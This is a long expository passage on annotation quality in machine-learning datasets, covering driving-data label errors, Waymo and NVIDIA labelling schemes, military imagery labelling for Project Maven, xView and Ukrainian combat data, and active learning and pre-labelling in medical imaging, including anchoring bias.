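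Boxes can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, during which a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres, but the dataset gives all boxes in a frame the same timestamp. If annotators fit a box to the laser points without correcting for this, the box marks where the car was slightly before or after that timestamp. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, estimated errors of up to 2.5 metres, which would cut the IoU of the 4-metre car above to 0.23. The errors grew with the speed of the object and were as common near the recording vehicle as far from it. The researchers studied only ten recordings from each of three datasets, and for one dataset they picked the ten fastest.

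They then added random errors of a similar size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, another public dataset. The AP of one detector, VoxelNeXt, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best system. Label errors are therefore large enough to matter when researchers rank detectors, but the test doesn't show whether the ranking would change, because Justo Miro and colleagues did not rescore the other system on the altered labels.

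Some datasets have a label for every lidar point instead of boxes around objects. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) cites a finding that at least 5.69% of the points in the validation set of nuScenes, a widely used dataset, have wrong labels.

A simple way to find missing labels is to check where a detector predicts an object with high confidence but the dataset has no box. Penquitt and colleagues found that this beat three purpose-built methods. On KITTI it caught 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right, but on Cityscapes the figures were only 44% and 28%. The method can't find objects that both the annotator and the detector missed.

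### How companies pick scenes from fleet data

Fleets record far more driving than people can label, and most of it is uneventful. One way to select clips is to save the seconds around the moment a driver intervenes, such as when a test driver grabs the wheel. Engineers can also program the car to save a clip under certain conditions, called triggers, such as hard braking or an object whose predicted class keeps changing.

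In silent running, which Tesla calls "shadow mode", a model calculates how it would drive, but a person controls the car. The car saves clips of moments when the model's plan and the driver's action differ. Sometimes the driver was wrong, so a person still has to review each clip. If the driver and the model both overlook a cyclist, the car doesn't save the clip.

Most public information about these methods comes from the companies. Outsiders can count label errors in a downloadable dataset, but they can't check how many hazards a private fleet's triggers miss.

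*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its stored recordings for unusual scenes. Waymo used rules to find events such as cyclists losing control or debris on the road, and Google's Gemini model to look for particular rare objects. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the driving.

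The 0.03% that Waymo gives as the frequency of such scenes is better read as a minimum, because the reviewers checked only what the search had selected, a form of verification bias. Many of the rules also depend on automatic labels, so an object that the detector missed may never trigger a rule. Waymo's evidence that its scenes are rarer than those in other datasets comes from scores given by Gemini, a model made by its sister company.

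### Waymo's ratings of driving behaviour

The scenes from this kind of search became the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, published in 2025. It contains 4,021 segments for testing end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. A rater finds the moment when a driving decision becomes necessary, such as when a scooter falls over ahead. An existing model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must show good driving.

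Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more if a path has several faults. Read literally, these rules would give 8 points to a path whose only fault was a collision. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, the minimum for driving that Waymo considers safe and feasible. Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts but do not report how many people scored each scene or how often they agreed.

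The *Rater Feedback Score* compares a model's path with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. At normal speeds, a model's path matches a rated one if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 metres per second. A path within tolerance gets the full rating. Outside it, the score drops quickly:

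score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

Here *d* is the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance or the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance, whichever is larger. At each of the two times, the calculation takes the highest score from the three rated paths. It then averages the two scores and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a model's path is closest to one rated 10, but is 1.5 metres to the side of it after 3 seconds. Then *d* is 1.5, and the 3-second score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. After 5 seconds the gap is 1.7 metres, which is within tolerance, so the path scores 10 and the average of the two scores is 6.6.

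An older measure, average distance error, is the average distance between the model's path and the one the car actually drove, so any departure from the recorded path counts as error. If the recorded car steered round an obstacle, a model that safely stopped behind the obstacle would have a large error, although raters might give both paths a 10. A model that followed the recorded path but passed slightly too close to a cyclist would have a small error and could still deserve a poor rating.

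Distance error and rater score were only mildly correlated among 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard. WayNet, for example, had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a larger distance error than many and one of the best rater scores. These differences don't show that a higher rater score predicts safer driving. To check the new score, Waymo added features that should help in rare scenes, such as more cameras, and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. That result is encouraging, but the check compared the score with the developers' expectations, not with crashes or near misses.

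The minimum score of 4 also hides differences among low-scoring paths. A model gets 4 for copying a path that raters gave 2. It also gets 4 for choosing a path unlike any of the three rated paths, whether that choice is dangerous or a sensible option that nobody rated.

### Labelling the reason for a manoeuvre

A rating shows that a path was good but not why, so several recent datasets, including DriveLMM-o1 and Impromptu VLA (both 2025), add written explanations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that the explanations in existing datasets are often too vague to explain a decision, for example when they advise caution or mention that the weather is sunny. Some also cite events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had seen the whole video.

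NVIDIA's annotators work in two stages to avoid this. They first watch only the two seconds before a key moment, usually about half a second before the car reacts, and mark what could have influenced the decision. Then they see the next six seconds, discard clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and choose what the car did from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. Finally, they write an explanation that uses only the causes marked in the first stage, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20%.

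People verify only about 10% of the data. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest from the video and the car's recorded movements. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the automatic labels with true-or-false questions, and its verdicts matched human ones 92% of the time. As with the medical graders, the overall agreement rate doesn't show how many bad labels GPT-5 would approve.

The human explanations are also reconstructions. An annotator who sees a car slow down near a pedestrian writes that it slowed for the pedestrian, but the driver may have been looking at a pothole. The label gives a plausible reason for the manoeuvre, which is useful for training, but it isn't evidence of what the driver was thinking.

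### Manoeuvres that nobody drove

Every label here describes a recording, which shows only what actually happened. When Waymo's raters judge an alternative path, they see it against what the other road users did on that occasion. Suppose the recorded car braked and a cyclist then moved into the gap. A path that keeps going appears to hit the cyclist, although the cyclist might have waited if the car had not slowed down. A path can also look safe only because another driver had already reacted to what the recorded car did.

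More raters would not solve this problem, because they would all be guessing about the same missing event. Silent running has the same limit because the model's plan never affects the traffic. The car can record that the model disagreed with the driver, but not what would have happened under the model's plan. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say that realistic simulation of the sensors would have cost too much. NVIDIA tested its model in simulation, where the car's choices do affect the traffic, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports 25% fewer close encounters than for a version trained only on paths. Whether the same would happen on a real street depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

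## Labelling military imagery and sensor data

Military annotators draw the same kinds of boxes and tracks as people who label street scenes, but their material is harder to label and they seldom learn whether they were right. Armies hide vehicles under nets and trees and put out decoys, so the most important objects are often the ones an annotator is most likely to miss. Those objects are also rare, and an air-defence launcher may appear in only a few frames in weeks of footage of empty road.

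Only people with a security clearance may see classified footage, so it cannot be labelled on ordinary crowd-work websites, and getting a second or third opinion on a label is expensive. The terrain and sensors also change between deployments, so old labels can be of little use. For example, a model trained on daylight video of a desert may next have to find vehicles in a snowy forest through a thermal camera.

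A military team often has no later result to check a label against. Damage assessment after a strike sometimes provides one, but only for objects that somebody chose to attack, which is another case of verification bias. The reference standard is therefore usually the label the analysts agreed on. If a decoy launcher fools all of them, it enters the dataset as a real one, and Dawid and Skene's method can't detect the mistake because all the annotators share it.

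### Project Maven's labels

Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone video, began in April 2017 with a memo from Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence. In the memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (Department of Defense, 2017), Work told a new team to "organize a data-labeling effort" and to add algorithms to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The team's first models were to detect and classify objects in video from the campaign against Islamic State.

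At the time, teams of three analysts watched this video. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led the project, wanted software to find and label the parts with activity. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) explains that analysts could then spend more time confirming what the software had highlighted. But an analyst who only confirms highlights won't correct the software when it misses something.

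Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the Project Maven team, said in a Pentagon press release in July 2017 that analysts and engineers were cleaning up the data. He said a commercial labelling company was providing services on classified and unclassified networks so that the department's own workforce could label it. The team focused first on 38 classes of object. In December 2017 it deployed its first product, an algorithm for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

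*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the best public account of how users' feedback reached the developers of the Maven Smart System, the later software that also supports targeting. Probasco interviewed people who worked on the system and watched an exercise of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to such exercises. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it.

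A complaint of this kind is less useful for training than a label, because an engineer who hears that a detector fails in snow still needs snowy images with correct boxes. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy. This was sensible, but it left no outputs to correct, so developers may get the fewest corrections from the conditions in which their algorithms perform badly.

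### The Sequoia contract

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, now runs the Maven programme. In a call for bids, NGA (2024) described a contract named Sequoia as its largest data-labelling effort to date. The labels are for Maven's computer vision, which detects, classifies and tracks objects, and for other programmes across the agency and the Department of Defense. NGA's *Contract Announcements* records that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, was awarded the contract on 25 September 2025, with a ceiling of $708.3 million. If the agency orders the full amount over the maximum term of seven years, it will spend about $100 million a year.

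Two developments in 2026 affect this work. The Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Two years earlier, Probasco found that the version she studied lacked this status and the guaranteed long-term funding it brings. In June 2026, Enabled Intelligence added half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video to its data library, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

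Only an outline of Sequoia is public. NGA posted the full call for bids on a classified website, and its public announcement doesn't give the object classes or the error rate NGA will accept. Probasco likewise left out details of the Maven Smart System because the military still uses it.

### How annotators built xView

A public dataset called xView shows the labelling work more clearly. The Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA built it with the satellite company DigitalGlobe. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) describe the process in *xView*. The dataset contains about a million objects in 60 classes, on satellite images covering more than 1,400 square kilometres. Most classes belong to one of seven parent groups, such as trucks, maritime vessels and buildings, none of which is specifically military.

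All the annotators worked at one site and could message the dataset's creators with questions, such as how a "facility" differs from a "building". Each annotator labelled every object of one general category in a one-kilometre square, skipping those less than about 20% visible. Annotators labelled a vehicle "pickup truck" only if they were sure it was one, and otherwise used the parent class, "truck". This avoids guesswork, but a detector that correctly reports a pickup can lose points when the reference label is only "truck".

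Quality control had three stages:

1. Annotators took turns reviewing one another's boxes for wrong categories, poor fit and duplicates.
2. Supervisors looked for invalid labels, empty squares and squares where annotators had missed objects, and used the results in training sessions.
3. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, labelled six squares from each batch themselves and compared the annotators' boxes with their own.

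To pass the expert stage, a batch needed a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.75, with boxes matched at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the experts marked 100 objects, the annotators had to find at least 95 of them, but could also draw about 31 boxes that matched nothing. The rule therefore allowed many more false boxes than missed objects.

An IoU threshold of 0.5 is strict for the smallest objects in xView, which are three metres, or ten pixels, across. A ten-by-ten box that sits two pixels too far right and two too low has an IoU of 0.47 and fails.

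The experts checked four batches, or about 24 squares, which is less than 2% of the dataset. That is enough to judge the labels for houses and cars, but a rare class may not appear in those squares at all. The most common classes have hundreds of thousands of examples and the rarest has fewer than 1,000, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). Lam and colleagues guaranteed only five examples of each class in each part of the dataset. If a test set has only five examples of a class, each one missed lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

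Some classes were hard to detect despite having many examples. In the creators' tests, a standard detector of the time reached a mean AP of 25.9 after training on image tiles of several sizes, and 14.6 with one size. It did well on passenger and cargo planes, which are large and usually stand on plain runways. It did worse on small cars, the second most common class, than on some rarer but larger objects. It scored below 1 on "pickup truck" and "hut/tent" in every test, although each had more than a thousand examples. Detectors have improved since 2018, but a five-metre pickup is still only about 17 pixels long at this resolution.

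The boxes also take in background and, in crowded scenes, parts of neighbouring objects, because their sides always run parallel to the edges of the image (*cofga*, 2021). A truck 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked diagonally, fills only about a third of its box. Rotated boxes would fit better but take longer to draw.

### Ukraine's battlefield video

Ukraine has far more combat footage than a peacetime army could collect. One of its video archives began in 2022 as a system that showed commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. The team behind it later began storing the video as a record of the war, and ThePrint reported that the archive was growing by five or six terabytes a day.

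Stored video becomes training data only after someone labels it. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most of the data comes from DELTA, the military's battle-management system, and companies use the dataset through the Avengers Labs platform.

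Some news reports describe the 5 million frames as 5 million videos, which would be far more footage. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 56 hours of continuous video. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the footage available to allies at more than two million hours. The labelled frames presumably come from many separate flights, but if both figures are right, annotators have labelled only a tiny part of the footage.

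Ukraine had already shared combat data with allies when Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, announced a more formal system on 20 January 2026. He said that allies would be able to train their software on the data, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. The platform existed by 12 March, according to a later Reuters report in the same newspaper, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers datasets that include ordinary and thermal images of aerial objects. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to it by June, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (Hubina, 2026).

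Britain signed an agreement on 24 August to become the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs. A month later, its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that must work without reliable communications or satellite navigation (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark joined on 18 November (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

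Companies pay nothing for the data but must license the resulting software to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. The Ukrainian ministry removes identifying details, releases the data after a delay and doesn't let British companies download the dataset, Livingstone reports. These terms are stricter than the "direct access" Ritters describes.

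According to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), another account of the New York Times report, companies can select videos by target and conditions, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, but cannot view the videos they use to train their models. Selecting by conditions should help developers test a model separately on snowy or dark scenes. The ban on viewing makes the labels harder to check than those of a public dataset such as KITTI.

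Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in the same report that the data may also be less useful in wars fought with other weapons and vehicles.

### Reported recognition accuracy

Published comparisons of people and military software are scarce. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. The drop in snow fits what soldiers told Probasco about the weather. But these figures are hard to interpret without knowing the number of images, the time allowed and whether the soldiers and Maven saw the same scenes. They also measure only how often tanks were recognised, so a system that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%. Maven's algorithms have been developed for more than two years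 since then, so the figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that its automated system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, day and night, and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not say how it calculated the 70%, but someone must have decided how many targets the videos contained. If both the software and the people counting missed a hidden vehicle, it isn't in that total, and the true share is lower.

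The head of a company that used Avengers Labs claimed a false-alarm rate below 5% in training, Fakti.bg reports. That could mean the share of empty frames that trigger an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the software examines 10,000 frames and finds 70 of the 100 that contain a target. If 5% of the 9,900 empty frames also trigger an alarm, there are 495 false alarms, and only about one alarm in eight is right. If instead 5% of all alarms are false, there are only about four false alarms. An army would need to know which rate the company meant, and whether it holds on new footage, before relying on the software.

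### Visual labels and military objectives

Even a perfect detector could not determine which objects an army may lawfully attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An annotator who writes "truck" records what the object looks like, but the same truck can look identical when it carries shells in the morning and flour in the afternoon.

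More detailed classes only partly solve this. A tank is military by nature, so a correct label nearly settles the test of contribution, but destroying a wrecked tank that its crew has abandoned may bring no advantage. "Infantry" is a less reliable guide, because the law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Annotators could label raised hands or a red cross where the camera can see them, but not a building's use if the evidence for it is an intercepted phone call. Nor could they label how many civilians will be nearby when the weapon arrives, which matters because even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

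In the exercises that Probasco describes, staff find, identify and locate possible targets, then narrow them down to the lawful ones as a separate task. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes one use for models trained on its data that has no such step after detection. A drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that action is an attack, people must judge beforehand whether it would be lawful to attack each thing in the area that the model might classify as a target.

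Fakti.bg reports that most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target, but that Russia and Ukraine have each used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones. Slovo i Dilo reports that the licences for Ukraine's data contain no separate human-rights provisions. Ukraine says the governments whose companies receive access are responsible for compliance with the Geneva Conventions.

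## Choosing what people label and letting the model label first

Hospitals, car fleets and armies record far more data than their experts can label. With *active learning*, the model chooses which examples people label next. With *pre-labelling*, it proposes a label for each example and people correct it. Many projects combine the two. Both can save a lot of work, but they also let a half-trained model influence the data it will learn from.

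### The active-learning loop

1. People label a small starting set.
2. Engineers train a model on these labels.
3. The software scores every unlabelled example by how much the model should learn from a label for it.
4. People label the examples with the highest scores.
5. Engineers retrain the model on all the labels collected so far.
6. The team repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out or the model stops improving on a separate test set.

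The usual score is the model's uncertainty, measured as *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the model assigns a 90% probability that a scan shows a tumour, the entropy is −(0.90 × log₂ 0.90 + 0.10 × log₂ 0.10), or 0.47 bits.

| Scan | Probability of a tumour | Entropy (bits) | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
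| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | First |
| B | 0.90 | 0.47 | Second |
| C | 0.99 | 0.08 | Last |

A scan with a 10% probability would tie with scan B, because entropy depends on how sure the model is and not on which answer it favours.

### Why the most uncertain images can be a poor choice

Neighbouring slices of a CT scan look almost identical, and so do video frames taken a tenth of a second apart. A model that is unsure about one is usually unsure about the others, so the hundred images with the highest uncertainty scores may all show the same problem. Labelling smaller batches helps because the model can learn from a few of these images before it picks more, but it requires more training runs.

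Other images have high entropy because nobody can read them. If a patient moved during the scan, the model may give a probability of 0.50, but a radiologist would be guessing too. One way to avoid choosing such images is to train several models and pick the images they disagree on, since a label for one of those would show which models are wrong. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) scores each image by taking the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their separate predictions. If four models all give 0.50, the score is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. If two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is still 0.50, but each model is almost certain, so the score is 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92.

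Neither score helps with scan C if it is healthy and all the models make the same mistake. The loop leaves that scan until last, and the error probably goes uncorrected. Random sampling gives the scan a known chance of reaching a person, so it makes sense to reserve part of every batch for random picks.

To avoid near-duplicates, a team can group similar images and take a few from each group. It can also add random noise to the scores, so that the software usually picks high-scoring images but not always the highest.

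### Random sampling as the baseline

Whether active learning appears to save labels depends on what researchers compare it with. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) tested five uncertainty-based methods on four public collections of 3D scans, showing the heart, the hippocampus, kidneys with tumours, and 15 abdominal organs. They simulated the labelling with scans that already had labels. Each method repeatedly selected small blocks of the scans to be labelled, under three labelling budgets per collection. The study took more than 7,500 training runs.

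All five methods beat plain random sampling overall, but that is a weak baseline in 3D scans because most randomly chosen blocks contain only background. The researchers therefore added a second baseline that drew about two-thirds of its blocks from in and around the organs and the rest at random, and none of the five methods reliably beat it. Plain entropy came closest, winning slightly more comparisons than it lost, and it did better overall than BALD.

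The results also varied with the labelling budget and the anatomy. With few labels, entropy and BALD were among the worst methods on three of the four collections because they picked such similar blocks. Adding noise to the scores made the methods more dependable at this stage, but helped less with more labels. On the 15 abdominal organs, the random strategies generally did better than active learning at every budget, and some actively trained models missed small organs such as the adrenal glands entirely. On the kidney scans, active learning did better because it selected kinds of background that the organ-focused baseline had left out. Models trained with that baseline marked tumours or kidneys where there were none.

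These comparisons count blocks, which is a poor measure of work. Selecting by entropy tends to favour blocks full of organs, and outlining those takes far longer than confirming that a block is empty, so it is unclear how many hours active learning would save, even compared with random sampling. The organ-focused baseline would also take extra work in a real project, because someone would first have to find the organs.

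A hospital can't easily settle the matter with its own scans, because comparing several methods means paying for the labelling several times, a problem Lüth and colleagues call the validation paradox. In January 2026, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) still presented beating random sampling as an achievement, offering a "simple and effective" method for 3D medical images. The choice of random baseline matters as much as the size of the improvement when judging such claims.

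The savings reported earlier for driving data come from automatic labelling, not from a better choice of scenes. Waymo's test used human labels for only a tenth of the recordings, but it doesn't show that a model would pick a better tenth than random selection would. A company could test its fleet triggers by having people label as many randomly chosen clips as triggered ones, then comparing models trained on each set.

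### AbdomenAtlas: 8,448 scans in three weeks

Pre-labelling has succeeded most clearly in outlining organs, which is slow to do by hand but fairly quick to check. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined pre-labelling with active learning in *AbdomenAtlas-8K* to outline the liver, spleen, kidneys, stomach, gallbladder, pancreas and two large blood vessels in 8,448 CT scans from at least 26 hospitals.

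The engineers started with public collections of scans, many of which had only one or a few organs outlined. After training on 2,100 of these scans, three different neural networks drew the missing outlines. The software then marked regions where the networks disagreed, where they were uncertain, or where they had assigned the same spot to two organs. It ranked the scans by the total size of the marked regions, and a senior radiologist corrected the top 5%. The engineers retrained the networks and repeated the process until the scans at the top of the list no longer needed changes.

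Many errors involved unusual anatomy. The networks left out the cavity of a stomach, a gallbladder's enlarged part, and the tail of a pancreas that a tumour had swollen. The radiologist's corrections helped most with the aorta. On scans from a hospital outside the project, the networks' Dice score for it rose from 72.3% to 83.7%. (The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes.)

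The researchers calculated the saving as follows:

| | By hand | With the model's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a person works on | 8,000 | 400 |
| Minutes per scan | 480 (8 organs at 60 minutes each) | 15 |
| Working hours | 64,000 | 100 |
| Time at 8 hours a day | 1,600 five-day weeks, or 30.8 years | 12.5 days |

The 8.5 days of computing and 12.5 days of corrections add up to 21 days, or three weeks. The claimed speed-up of 533 times comes from dividing 1,600 weeks by three, although the 1,600 weeks have five days each and the three weeks have seven.

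The estimate for manual work is high. It assumes an hour per organ, which is the top of a published range of 30 to 60 minutes. When two of the project's annotators timed themselves, a whole scan took them about 230 minutes, and at that rate the job would take about 15 years. Many scans also came with human outlines for some organs, which nobody would have needed to redraw.

The 100 hours leave out the final check, in which two junior radiologists looked through all 8,448 scans. If that took one minute per scan, it added 141 hours, more than the corrections took. Doctors would then have spent about 240 hours instead of 30,700, which is still less than a hundredth of the time, before allowing for the outlines that already existed.

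The quality of the uncorrected outlines is harder to determine. In a test on 1,000 scans with known answers, the software flagged 93% of the errors on average, but only 74% of those in liver outlines. The junior radiologists changed the outlines on just 55 scans in their final check, which could mean that the outlines were good or that the check was quick.

Qu and colleagues also report that the networks' outlines resembled those of two human annotators more closely than the annotators' outlines resembled each other. But this test covered only 17 scans, and the annotators had made theirs by editing the software's outlines. When two people separately edit the same draft, each version usually stays closer to the draft than to the other version, even if the draft is poor.

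Pooling public collections can also bring in the same scan twice, and a scan that ends up in both the training and test sets inflates the model's score. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) describes how the developers of a version with 5,195 scans looked for duplicates by comparing short codes that are similar for similar images, then inspecting the close matches by eye.

Tumours are harder to label than organs. A radiologist can see that an outline cuts off part of the liver, but often can't tell from the image alone whether a shadow is cancer. The networks produced 51,852 tumour outlines, but in a test on 392 scans of people without tumours, they marked a kidney tumour in 37. According to *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025), radiologists have since looked at the tumour outlines in a later version of the dataset, but no biopsies confirm them.

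### Language models that pre-label clinical notes

A discharge summary can contain facts missing from the hospital's structured records, such as whether the patient is homeless or lives alone. For research on opioid addiction, Pagare, Bheesetti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find 13 such factors in 2,636 summaries (*Augmenting large language models to predict social determinants of mental health*).

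An expert first labelled 200 notes by hand. Four mental-health experts then tried different instructions for the language model until its labels correlated with the human ones above a threshold of 0.8, which took 15 rounds. They used the best instructions to have the model label the remaining notes, then reviewed and corrected its labels. A classifier trained on the data reached an accuracy of 89.0% to 98.5%, depending on which labels the researchers used for training and testing.

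When a team chooses the best of many attempts, the measured agreement overstates how well that attempt will do on new notes, unless the team measures it on texts it didn't use to make the choice. A high correlation can also hide a consistent mistake, such as missing homelessness whenever a note says only that the patient is "staying with friends".

Tian and colleagues accept that language models generally make text annotation more efficient, but say this needs new testing in medicine. Even outside medicine, the evidence on speed is mixed. Wu and colleagues list a 2020 system that made annotators 35% faster at matching names in a text to entries in a database, but a later experiment found no time saved.

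### How suggestions anchor annotators

That experiment also measured how much suggestions change people's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model, and a control group did not. On the main set of excerpts, the control group took 54 seconds per excerpt and the workers who saw suggestions took 66 to 91, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain part of the difference.

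The workers who saw the model's suggestions felt more confident and more often chose tags that matched the model's. When the researchers used these tags as the reference standard, the same model scored higher. This shows that a model's suggestions can raise its score by influencing the tags it is scored against. The shift doesn't prove that the tags became worse, because themes are a matter of opinion.

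In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They showed greenhouse-gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, to 2,784 people and planted errors in some of the figures. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the annotation rules. In medical labelling, an error of this last kind would be a tidy outline that follows the wrong definition of the organ's edge.

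Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors people would have made without them. Some errors came from the difficulty of the task. In one table the suggested figure was correct, but people had to know the accounting rules to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

People also flagged slightly fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value, so a tool should make correcting a label about as easy as accepting it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

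Adding a second reviewer only partly solves the problem. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers can be anchored too, and that reviewing is almost as tedious as annotating. Annotators who see the same suggestion can also copy the same mistake, which raises kappa, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. For *WORD* (2021), a set of abdominal CT scans, an oncologist avoided the problem by drawing every outline from scratch. The main worry was low-contrast edges, where a draft can easily sway the annotator.

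### Checking for anchoring with a blind sample

Few projects can afford to do everything from scratch, but most can have people label a random sample *blind*, without seeing the model's suggestions. Suppose a model suggests a lung nodule in 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen scans and none in the other 900. One group of radiologists sees the suggestions and another labels the same scans blind. These figures are invented:

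| | Blind | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scans where radiologists added a nodule the model had not suggested | 45 | 18 |
| Scans where radiologists rejected a suggested nodule | 30 | 12 |
| Scans labelled as having a nodule | 115 | 106 |
| Agreement with the model | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The radiologists who saw suggestions added fewer nodules of their own and rejected fewer of the model's. These two effects partly cancelled out, so the total number of scans with a nodule hardly changed, and a team that compared only the totals would probably miss the problem. Agreement with the model rose by 4.5 percentage points, which a developer might mistake for better accuracy.

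The radiologists should be assigned to the groups at random, since a stricter group would produce different labels even without the model's suggestions. Even then, a difference between the groups shows only that the suggestions influenced people. The suggestions may have helped, for example by pointing out faint nodules that the radiologists working without them overlooked. To check, a panel can judge the scans on which the two sets of labels differ, without knowing which group produced which label. If the panel mostly sides with the labels made without suggestions, the suggestions are making the labels worse.

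The sample must include examples that the software rates as easy, because people may not have looked at them closely. In a project like AbdomenAtlas, these are the 95% of scans below the cut-off for correction. If blind readers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen scans, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The test set should consist entirely of randomly chosen examples with blind labels, since active learning would fill it with unusual cases and pre-labelling would favour the model.

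### When each method pays

Pre-labelling is worthwhile when checking a draft label is much quicker than making one from scratch. If drawing an outline takes 30 minutes and checking one takes two, pre-labelling saves time even if people must redraw most of the drafts. It saves little time on a yes-or-no question that an expert can answer in ten seconds, and it still risks anchoring the expert to the model's answer.

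Active learning is worth trying when the team has a large pool of unlabelled data, labels are expensive and the model can be retrained often. The team should check in a trial that it beats a sensible form of random sampling before relying on it. With only a few hundred scans, labelling them all is usually simpler. If the budget doesn't cover that, a random sample that includes every organ or object class is safer than a sample selected by a model that has had little training.

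Few people have clearance to label secret data, which makes both methods more attractive but also makes their errors harder to find. The same few analysts may have to correct the model's draft labels and label the blind sample. They should label the blind sample before they get used to how the model labels. The software also has to run on the classified network, so the team may not be able to use the best commercial models.

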